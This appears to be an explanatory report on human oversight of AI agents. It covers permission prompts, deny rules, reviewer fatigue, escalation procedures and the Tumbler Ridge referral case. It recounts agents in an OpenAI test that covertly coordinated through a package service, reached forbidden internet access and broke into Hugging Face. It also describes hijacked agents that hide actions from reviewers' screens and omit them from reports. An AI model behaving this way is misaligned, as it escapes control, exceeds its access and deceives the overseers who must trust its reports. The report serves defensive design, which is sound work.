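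Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't prove that they judge them better. Users may reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they prefer a different design, not because it is unsafe. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a request to list files. If 39% of plans and only 3% of requests needed changes, perfect reviewers would produce the same figures. To compare catch rates, researchers would have to plant equally harmful steps in plans and in individual requests.

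There are still good reasons to expect plan approval to help. One review can cover dozens of actions, so the reviewer can spend longer on it. A plan also shows how the steps fit together. Looking up an address and sending an email may each seem harmless, but a reviewer who sees the whole plan can notice that it would send customers' addresses to an outsider.

However, after the user approves a plan, the agent may encounter a prompt injection that changes what it does. The plan may also omit the detail that makes an action harmful, such as the account that will receive a payment. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan also starts auto mode, in which the action classifier replaces most permission prompts. The shop might have its manager approve a plan to refund everyone who received a kettle from a faulty batch, then use ordinary code to check each refund's customer and amount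 against the plan.

### Prohibitions, limits and fallbacks

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to combine these options. The software first blocks anything that matches a deny rule, then allows anything that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. Auto mode follows a broadly similar order but sends most of the rest to the classifier. Users can add ask rules for commands they always want to decide on themselves.

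According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all permission prompts. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", is less dependable. The classifier treats it as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

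A system can forbid an agent to do something and still let a person do it. Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes it harder to approve the action out of habit.

Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro combine several of these methods, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. They forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion, and leave most other decisions to the classifier. One engineer uses auto mode for all his coding. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out.

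A spending limit reduces *L* without requiring anyone to judge individual actions. The shop might let its agent refund up to $50 without approval. It also needs a daily limit on total refunds, because otherwise an attacker could make a hundred claims for $49. Once the agent reaches the daily limit, a person can look at the pattern of refunds and decide whether to raise the limit.

When an action could cause a very large loss, the shop can require two people to approve it. If each independently catches 17% of harmful actions, together they catch 1 − 0.83², or about 31%. In the example, a second approver would raise the loss prevented from $170 to about $310 and double the review time. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because two people with the same information tend to miss the same things and each may rely on the other. The agent must not be one of the approvers. By default,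 Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from approving its own proposed changes to shared code and from merging changes that no person has approved.

If the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode repeatedly blocks actions, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves an action. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems, which the user may be able to supply. But they could also mean that a hijacked agent keeps trying, and the fallback would then give it a chance to persuade the user. In automated runs with nobody available to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues working, so silence isn't treated as approval.

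Aljumaily and colleagues propose a limit on approval requests, which worked fairly well in their simulation of a compromised model with no fixed rules. With a limit of one request per task, the share of runs with a severe action fell from 100% to 17.3%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 99.5% to 95.4%.

### When fixed rules are better than approval

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the first request and the thousandth, takes almost no effort to apply, and isn't affected by persuasion. If the shop never has a good reason to send money to a new account, *V* is close to zero and asking a person can only add work and risk.

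In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, adding human approval for the most severe actions did not improve the strictest monitor, because it already blocked every such action. Review helped when people checked less severe actions that the rules permitted, after the agent had read untrusted content. With a compromised model, this reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. The simulation assumed that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, far more than Anthropic's testers caught, so the real benefit could be much smaller. Still, the results suggest that people should review actions that rules can't reliably classify as safe or harmful, which aren't always the most dangerous ones.

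How well fixed rules work depends on the people who write them. When Aljumaily and colleagues gave each of the monitor's rules a 20% chance of being missing, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and human review lowered it only to 0.80. The quality of the code also matters. Of 33 variations of their attacks, a simple check of the values in each call let through 18, a more careful version let through 6, and the strictest monitor let through 1. Claude Code's deny rules have a related weakness. Anthropic warns that in Code Mode, where the agent writes code that calls its tools, it can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match.

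A rule can also be too strict. A ban on late refunds, for example, would turn away a customer whom the manager had promised one. The shop could relax the ban for loyal customers, but it would then need to define loyalty, and a fraudster could try to meet the definition. If such cases are rare and the manager can remember her calls, asking her probably takes less work than writing a better rule.

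## How to put a decision to a person so that it gets judged

Suppose the shop's agent prepares the late refund for the $340 espresso machine. The customer says the manager promised the refund by phone. In the support office, Priya sees a permission prompt that reads "Agent wants to run issue_refund on order 48213. Reason: approved by manager." Below it are buttons to approve or deny.

Priya has almost no basis for choosing between them. To make a real decision, she needs the relevant facts, enough time, the skill to interpret what she sees, the authority to refuse, and a source of information other than the agent's own account.

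The prompt leaves out the amount and the missed deadline, so Priya lacks facts. Forty more prompts are waiting, and phoning the manager would take longer than answering ten of them. If the customer had attached a photograph of the machine's pump, she might not know whether it showed a fault or ordinary limescale. If the shop scores its staff on how many requests they close and makes them justify every refusal in writing, she is formally allowed to refuse but discouraged from doing so. "Approved by manager" looks like an entry in the shop's records, but the agent took it from the customer's email. Checking it against the agent's summary of the case won't help Priya, because the summary repeats the claim from that email.

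Real prompts have similar faults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even a short command can be uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

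People also rely on the agent's own account when they have other options. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its output afterwards, they relied heavily on its plan as a faithful description of what it had done. Yet one developer estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, and so confident that nobody could tell.

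### Fatigue, deference and lost practice

Even a well-informed reviewer may decide badly, for at least three different reasons that call for different remedies.

Approval fatigue comes from the number of prompts and probably explains much of the fall in catch rates during Anthropic's sessions. Product design contributes to it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that escalating more actions can make a system less safe. The reviewers were simulated, so the shop can't use the results to find its own limit.

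Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect Priya as early as her first prompt of the morning. If the screen recommends approval, she may look for reasons to agree, and showing her fewer prompts won't prevent that.

The irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is a slower problem. Automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the hardest part, which is to monitor the system and take over when it fails. It also removes the practice that kept them good at the job. After a year in which the agent has handled every ordinary refund, Priya may no longer remember what one looks like. Unlike fatigue, this can't be fixed by a night's sleep. A more reliable agent makes the problem worse because it gives her less practice at catching the failures that remain.

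In real work these effects are hard to separate from each other, or from trust that an agent has earned. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

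Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. But they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during 2025. If the code got better, some of the extra approvals were correct.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these effects to argue that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some steps in the argument rest on studies of agents, and others on evidence from older automation, medicine or chatbots.

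| Link in the argument | Evidence about agents | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more prompts and output than people can follow, so people stop reading closely | Developer interviews, vendors' reports and first-person accounts | Boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles |
| Overloaded people use shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent plan | Developer interviews and early work on coding assistants | Experiments with decision aids and chatbots |
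| People who delegate a task lose skill at it | Mostly self-reports | Doctors who used AI in colonoscopy, and people who wrote essays with a chatbot |
| People who have lost skill and awareness intervene badly | Developers' reports that agent-written code is hard to fix | Decades of research on automation, including aviation |
| Careless approvals become training data, so agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve | Agents that conceal failures, but no demonstration of the whole loop | Chatbots that flatter their users, who prefer them |

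The evidence about agents mostly concerns how people behave while they are overseeing them. There is much less evidence of lasting skill loss, the boldest part of the claim. To show such a loss, researchers would have to measure how well people find planted errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves. The colonoscopy research makes a loss plausible, but doing a task and checking an agent's version of it are different skills.

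However, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more silent defects after they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. Overseeing an agent may therefore build people's skill if they learn what they missed. Most reviewers probably don't, so their skill may erode instead.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The second is that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The difference in the task is real, but the speed of change is a weaker argument because it could also bring agents that make fewer mistakes. Bainbridge's irony would then apply to the remaining mistakes.

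### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review, so a manager can't infer much about how a developer answers permission prompts from how carefully they read code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

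The seven types of action included running destructive commands and changing live systems. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet or connected tools.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve.

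Respondents described their own habits at one point in time, so their answers can't show that awareness causes carelessness. Only 46 developers reported knowing of no incidents, which makes the 43% imprecise. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it may also be sensible, and the survey didn't ask whether the approved actions did any damage.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without proper scrutiny. This association suggests a remedy, since a diff gives people something concrete to check, as Wu and colleagues point out. A person can inspect code the agent has already written, but someone approving an action has to predict its effect.

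### When the request is part of the attack

All of this assumes an honest agent. If the agent has read a prompt injection, the attacker may be influencing the text on the approval screen.

The simplest way to mislead a reviewer is to leave something out of the description of the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a report emailed to their boss. A hijacked agent adds a blind copy to the attacker and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the email. A reviewer who carefully compares the description with the task will find that they match.

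An attacker can also use the time between approval and execution. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software that agents run on. In four of the eight where they could measure it, the action could change after someone had approved it. None of the seven runtimes where they could measure it limited how many approval requests an agent could send in one run. A hijacked agent could therefore bury one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relays a similar warning from Google DeepMind, which expects attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

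The agent usually writes the report at the end of the job too. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent that a malicious message hijacks into sending out private data and then deleting the evidence. The shop's agent could issue 201 refunds and list only 200 of them in its daily summary. The manager would find nothing wrong, however carefully she read it. She needs to compare the summary with a list from the payment system that the agent can't edit. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

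People seldom notice this kind of deception unaided. Li and colleagues had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents compromised by an attack. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. When the only protection was a static notice, participants sensed a risk 8.6% of the time and identified the attack 2.7% of the time.

### Rebuilding the refund prompt

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could later work out what had happened. Priya's prompt gives her none of this information. A better prompt would contain five items.

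| Item | Original prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | "Run issue_refund on order 48213" | Pay back $340, the full price of one espresso machine |
| Destination | Missing | The card that paid for the order, ending 4417 |
| Origin of the request | "Approved by manager" | A customer's email says the manager agreed by phone. The shop has no record of this |
| Departure from the task | Missing | The agent may refund returns made before the deadline. This one is 14 days late |
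| Means of reversal | Missing | Staff can cancel the payment until 6 p.m. After that, only the customer can send it back |

The new prompt should go to the manager with the question "Did you agree to this refund?" "Approve or deny?" would encourage her to trust whatever the screen recommends. Wang and colleagues found that some products let people edit an action as well as approve or reject it. With that option, the manager could change the amount if she had promised only half.

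European rules on bank payments are a precedent for the first two items. Kodathala and colleagues explain that people must see the amount and the payee when they authorise a remote payment, and that any change to either cancels the authorisation.

Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence that the contents of a prompt matter. Their volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests when the screen showed a short description, 43.3% when it showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also showed the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% with the fullest screen, which presented the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of the consequence.

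Most of the gain therefore came from giving people the facts. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% is uncertain because, with 20 people per screen, the data are also consistent with no improvement. None of the four screens had a separate line on how to reverse the action, so only reasoning supports that part of the redesign.

Each line of the new prompt has to come from a source other than the agent. Ordinary software can copy the amount and card from the actual payment instruction and look up the deadline in the order database. Kodathala and colleagues tested this approach with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when trusted software built the screen from the action itself. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The study included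 no human approvers, so it shows that the screen contained enough information to expose the attacks, but not that a busy manager would use it.

The manager's approval should cover only this payment. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software in which an approval lapses if the target, the amount or the relevant circumstances change. For example, if someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval lapses. In the shop, the manager's approval should lapse if the customer first gets the $340 back through the card company.

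A fuller prompt takes more time and attention. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the fullest screen, about twice as long as with the shortest, and found it considerably more demanding. The shop can spare that effort for a few late refunds a week, but probably not for every routine one. The full screen also didn't help when harm built up over several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests whether they saw the log or the statement of consequences. And if the software gets the consequence wrong, a confident statement could mislead the manager just as the agent's description misled Priya. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend linking each statement to its evidence and saying where evidence is missing, as the line "The shop has no record of this" does.

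### Delays, rotation, planted tests and second reviewers

Several measures aim to keep reviewers alert once the prompt itself is good. Most of them come from other fields.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, such as requiring people to record their own view before they see the agent's, or letting them choose whether and when to see its output. They cite research in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI advice, though people tended to like them less. That research concerned decision aids, not agents requesting permission.

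Li and colleagues' experiment is closer, although it tested interruptions, not delays. The rate at which people sensed a risk rose from 8.6% with the static notice to 25% with alerts that interrupted their work. The alerts helped most where checking was easy. The rate rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task where people had to work out whether a message was authentic. Many people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing alerts, apparently because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected. A forced pause before the manager can approve would therefore probably help only if she could use it to check something, such as a call log.

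Rotation means moving people between reviewing and other work, or sharing reviews so that nobody handles too many from one agent. Yu and colleagues suggest rotation and rechecking any long unbroken run of approvals by one person, but they tested neither. Mitchell and colleagues' case for rotation also draws on other kinds of work. Rotation has a drawback for the shop, because the employee who knows that one café always orders through the same clerk can't use that knowledge when somebody else is reviewing.

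Planted tests have a better record, at least for measuring performance. Airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them, and Anthropic used a similar method when it showed its testers a dangerous command. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals that the software blocks before they take effect, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a test should get a break, a change of task or retraining.

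It is less clear that such tests make people better reviewers. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after feedback, but practice may explain part of that. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the testing is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. For example, if the shop counts only missed frauds, Priya can get a perfect score by refusing everyone.

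Mitchell and colleagues also propose an additional reviewer for consequential actions, but cite no test of this on agents. Only 21% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had a second developer review agent-written code. To be independent, the reviewers should answer without seeing each other's decision, and neither should benefit from an approval. They also need different information. For example, a warehouse worker can check whether the espresso machine has been returned.

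## Deciding what to do once something has been flagged

Suppose the shop's abuse reviewer notices that nine refund claims from nine accounts use the same photograph of a cracked kettle. She has to decide whether to refuse the refunds, suspend the accounts, switch off the agent or report the claims to the card companies. One fraudster may control all nine accounts, but one account could instead belong to an honest customer who threw the broken kettle away and copied a picture from a forum.

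Detection identifies cases that deserve attention. Someone must then decide how to act on each one, usually with incomplete facts, and a wrong decision has bad consequences for somebody. Catch rates measure only detection. The decision is often a judgement call because people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about how much evidence an action requires.

Whether to suspend a flagged account depends on the cost of each mistake, as does the choice between allowing and forbidding an agent's action. Suspension is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the loss that suspending a fraudulent account would prevent and *C* is the cost of suspending an honest customer.

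Suppose suspending a fraudulent account saves a shop $500. If driving away an honest customer costs $50, the shop should suspend any account with more than about a 9% chance of fraud. If losing that customer costs $500, the threshold is 50%. Two managers who agree that an account has a 30% chance of fraud will make opposite decisions if one assumes the $50 cost and the other assumes $500. A better detector would settle their disagreement only if it moved the estimate below about 9% or above 50%.

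### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, a user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged the messages and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

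On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She then killed herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. On 26 February, its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain why it had not referred the account to the police earlier (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it. From what they could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

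O'Leary added that OpenAI had since revised its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria cover users who may be about to commit violence but haven't discussed a target, means or time. OpenAI would refer the account to the police under these criteria.

She also disclosed that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed it, and the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, says the shooter used various accounts after the ban.

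### What failed

The automated system worked as intended in June 2025, bringing the messages to people's attention. The threshold is more likely to have been at fault. The ban came more than seven months before the shooting (CP24, 2026), so there may have been no imminent plan to find. A rule that requires imminence will exclude a dangerous person who is not about to act, however carefully staff apply it.

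It is disputed whether staff applied the rule correctly. People suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed it posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

The process for escalating reviewers' concerns also looks weak. Alarmed employees could take their concern to the company's leaders, but the matter apparently ended when the leaders refused. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, which suggests that nobody with that training had a formal role in the June decision.

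Missing the second account was a separate failure, and a lower threshold for calling the police wouldn't have prevented it. If staff had known that someone banned over violent messages had come back, they might have reconsidered the case and judged the risk differently, even under the old criteria. O'Leary didn't describe what the second account contained, so it's hard to say how much difference this would have made.

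### Privacy, over-reporting and hindsight

There are serious objections to a much lower threshold. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, or are angry or frightened. Some might stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them, and so miss any encouragement to seek help.

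Over-reporting is hard to avoid when threats are rare. In a hypothetical case, a company reviews 10,000 users whose messages mention violence, and ten of them are planning an attack. If reviewers refer eight of those ten and 5% of everyone else, the police receive the names of about 500 harmless people along with the eight. The police then have to work out which referrals concern a real plan, and fewer than 2% of them do.

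The June decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), British Columbia's government asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A call about her messages might have led them to act again, or they might only have recorded it.

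OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account has the same problem, because OpenAI made it knowing what had happened. A fairer test would be to give reviewers a batch of old cases that includes this one, withhold the outcomes, and count how many they refer. If they referred this account along with half the batch, the new criteria would look much less impressive.

### The lawsuits and proposed rules

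In September 2026, witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in California later that month. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

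On 18 November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. McIntyre reports that the company argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had pointed to a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also want to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed, which would prevent the public from judging how alarming the messages were.

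If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, companies will mostly use their own criteria to decide whom to refer, unless legislators step in. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urge the Canadian government to bring consumer chatbots under its planned online safety law. If the plaintiffs win, companies may protect themselves by referring far more people. They may also discourage staff from writing down their concerns, since the reviewers' alleged recommendation is now part of the case against OpenAI.

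### Choosing a response to a security alert

Security teams make similar decisions, usually with lower stakes and less time. The shop's options differ in what they stop and in how much harm a mistake does.

| Action | What it stops | Cost if the alarm was false | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a customer's account | Claims from that account, until the fraudster opens another | An honest customer can't get a refund | Yes, but the customer may not return |
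| Revoke the agent's access to payments | All refunds by the agent | Employees process refunds by hand | Yes, within minutes |
| Stop the whole service | Anything the agent could do | Lost sales and unanswered customers | Yes, but the sales are gone |
| Notify an outside victim | Further harm to that victim, if they can act on the warning | Wasted work for the victim and some embarrassment for the shop | No |

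If the agent starts sending odd refunds, the operator on duty should probably revoke its access to payments before anyone knows the cause. Handling refunds manually for an hour costs the shop little, and the pause gives staff time to investigate. The shop can be slower to suspend nine customers, especially if it can hold their refunds in the meantime.

A company cannot undo a police referral, because the police will already know what it told them. But it has options between referring a user and closing the case, such as removing the user's name from the messages and showing them to an outside specialist.

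### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report gives an unusually detailed record of several opportunities its staff had to intervene before the break-in. The package service in the table supplied software to the agents, and they had turned it into a message board.

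| Date | Who or what noticed | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the package service's collapse | Responders took the service offline that day, and testing resumed on 7 July |
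| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, established the link and blocked the test entirely |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. At the time, a network scan may have looked like the test working as intended, because ExploitGym is supposed to make agents carry out attacks. But the staff also knew that the agents were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network, which was not part of the test's design.

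According to OpenAI, an internal team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July weren't aware of it or didn't grasp its significance. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let testing resume, and early on 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings and reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, takes a similar view. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should have"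 done so.

Delay also did damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the hour mattered. By 14:43 the agents had stolen credentials that let them read 956 of the company's stored secrets. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. After an alert later that month, AISI's staff stopped all their runs within an hour.

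Hugging Face had meanwhile found the intrusion on its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorting through its security data flagged the compromise after the attacker had spent a weekend moving through its systems. The company closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

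By talking to each other, the two companies learned facts that neither had alone. OpenAI's responders had found credentials but didn't know how the agents had used them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that OpenAI's package service appeared in its investigation. An organisation that suspects it has harmed someone therefore has a reason to call before it is certain, since the victim may hold the missing evidence.

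For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. The alert on 27 June was accurate, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed it among the most severe. On 19 July, even if the page had taken 30 minutes to arrive, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

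OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company already knew what the agents had done when it tuned the monitors in its investigation, so the estimate may be too favourable.

### An escalation procedure

An organisation can prepare for flagged cases by writing down which signs require escalation, who receives the case and how quickly they must act. It needs separate criteria for separate actions, because the evidence that justifies pausing an agent may not justify suspending a customer. For example, a shop's rule might be that the operator on duty revokes an agent's access to payments if it attempts three refunds above its limit within an hour.

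The criteria should also allow exceptions, so that a reviewer who is worried about a case that meets none of them can escalate it with a sentence explaining why. OpenAI's old threshold shows the danger of a closed list, but requiring staff to report anything worrying would bring back over-reporting. A reasonable compromise is to let any reviewer send an exception to a second person, and to require stronger evidence before the organisation acts externally.

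Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop the system without asking a manager. The organisation should name that person and a deputy, check that the controls work, and have both people practise using them. OpenAI is building software to end a test if nobody answers an alert. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a fix may address only the part of the problem that people have understood. Whoever approves a restart should read every earlier alert about the same system, including those that staff dismissed. At OpenAI, this would have alerted leaders to the message board before testing resumed.

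When people disagree, the record should include the decision, the reasons for it and the objections, all written before anyone knows the outcome. If the objector is the person who has read the material most closely, someone who took no part in the decision should review the case. Without a written objection, an organisation can't tell later whether its reviewers missed a danger or its leaders overruled them, and those failures need different remedies. This is a reason to record objections even though lawyers may worry that they will appear in court.

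Difficult cases may also need outside experts, such as a psychologist or a forensic investigator. The organisation should arrange access to them in advance, under terms that protect users' privacy, because finding one can take longer than the time available for a decision. It should also prepare the tools it may need. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the analysis. The staff had to use an open-weights model on their own servers instead, and the company now advises others to have one ready.

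Finally, somebody has to review the cases that staff did not escalate. Staff discover false alarms when they look into escalated cases, but a wrongly closed case stays hidden until the harm occurs. The shop could recheck a random sample of closed cases each month, along with every case in which someone objected. The reviewers shouldn't know the original decision.

An organisation should also recheck old cases whenever it changes its criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules several months before her letter, so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. She didn't say whether OpenAI had applied the revised rules to accounts it had already banned. Such a check might have brought the June account back to reviewers in time to act, but it would have required OpenAI to keep banned users' conversations for months, including those of the many who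 posed no threat.

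## Whether security training changes what people do

An escalation procedure works only if somebody recognises a suspicious case and reports it. Organisations usually try to teach both through security training, which can aim at awareness (knowing that a risk exists), skill (being able to detect it when looking for it) or habit (looking for it unprompted during ordinary work).

Priya, the shop's support employee, may know that customers' emails can contain hidden instructions. If someone hands her ten emails and says that some are attacks, she may pick them out. On a busy afternoon, she may still approve a refund without opening the customer's email.

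| | How to measure it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A quiz or survey | Ask Priya what prompt injection is |
| Skill | A test in which people know they are looking for attacks | Have her sort ten emails into safe and malicious |
| Habit | An unannounced test during ordinary work | Plant a fake attack among her usual requests |

A quiz score establishes only awareness, because the question itself tells Priya which risk to think about. At work, nobody does that for her.

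### Field trials of phishing training

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and direct anyone who clicks to a training page. Staff do not know when the next test will arrive, so these programmes measure how they habitually respond. Several programmes have involved thousands of people.

One of the most careful trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees. The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent everyone one fake email a month. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was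 either static or interactive, and generic or adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

Training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5%, or 1.7 percentage points on average. Which email people received mattered far more. About 2% clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

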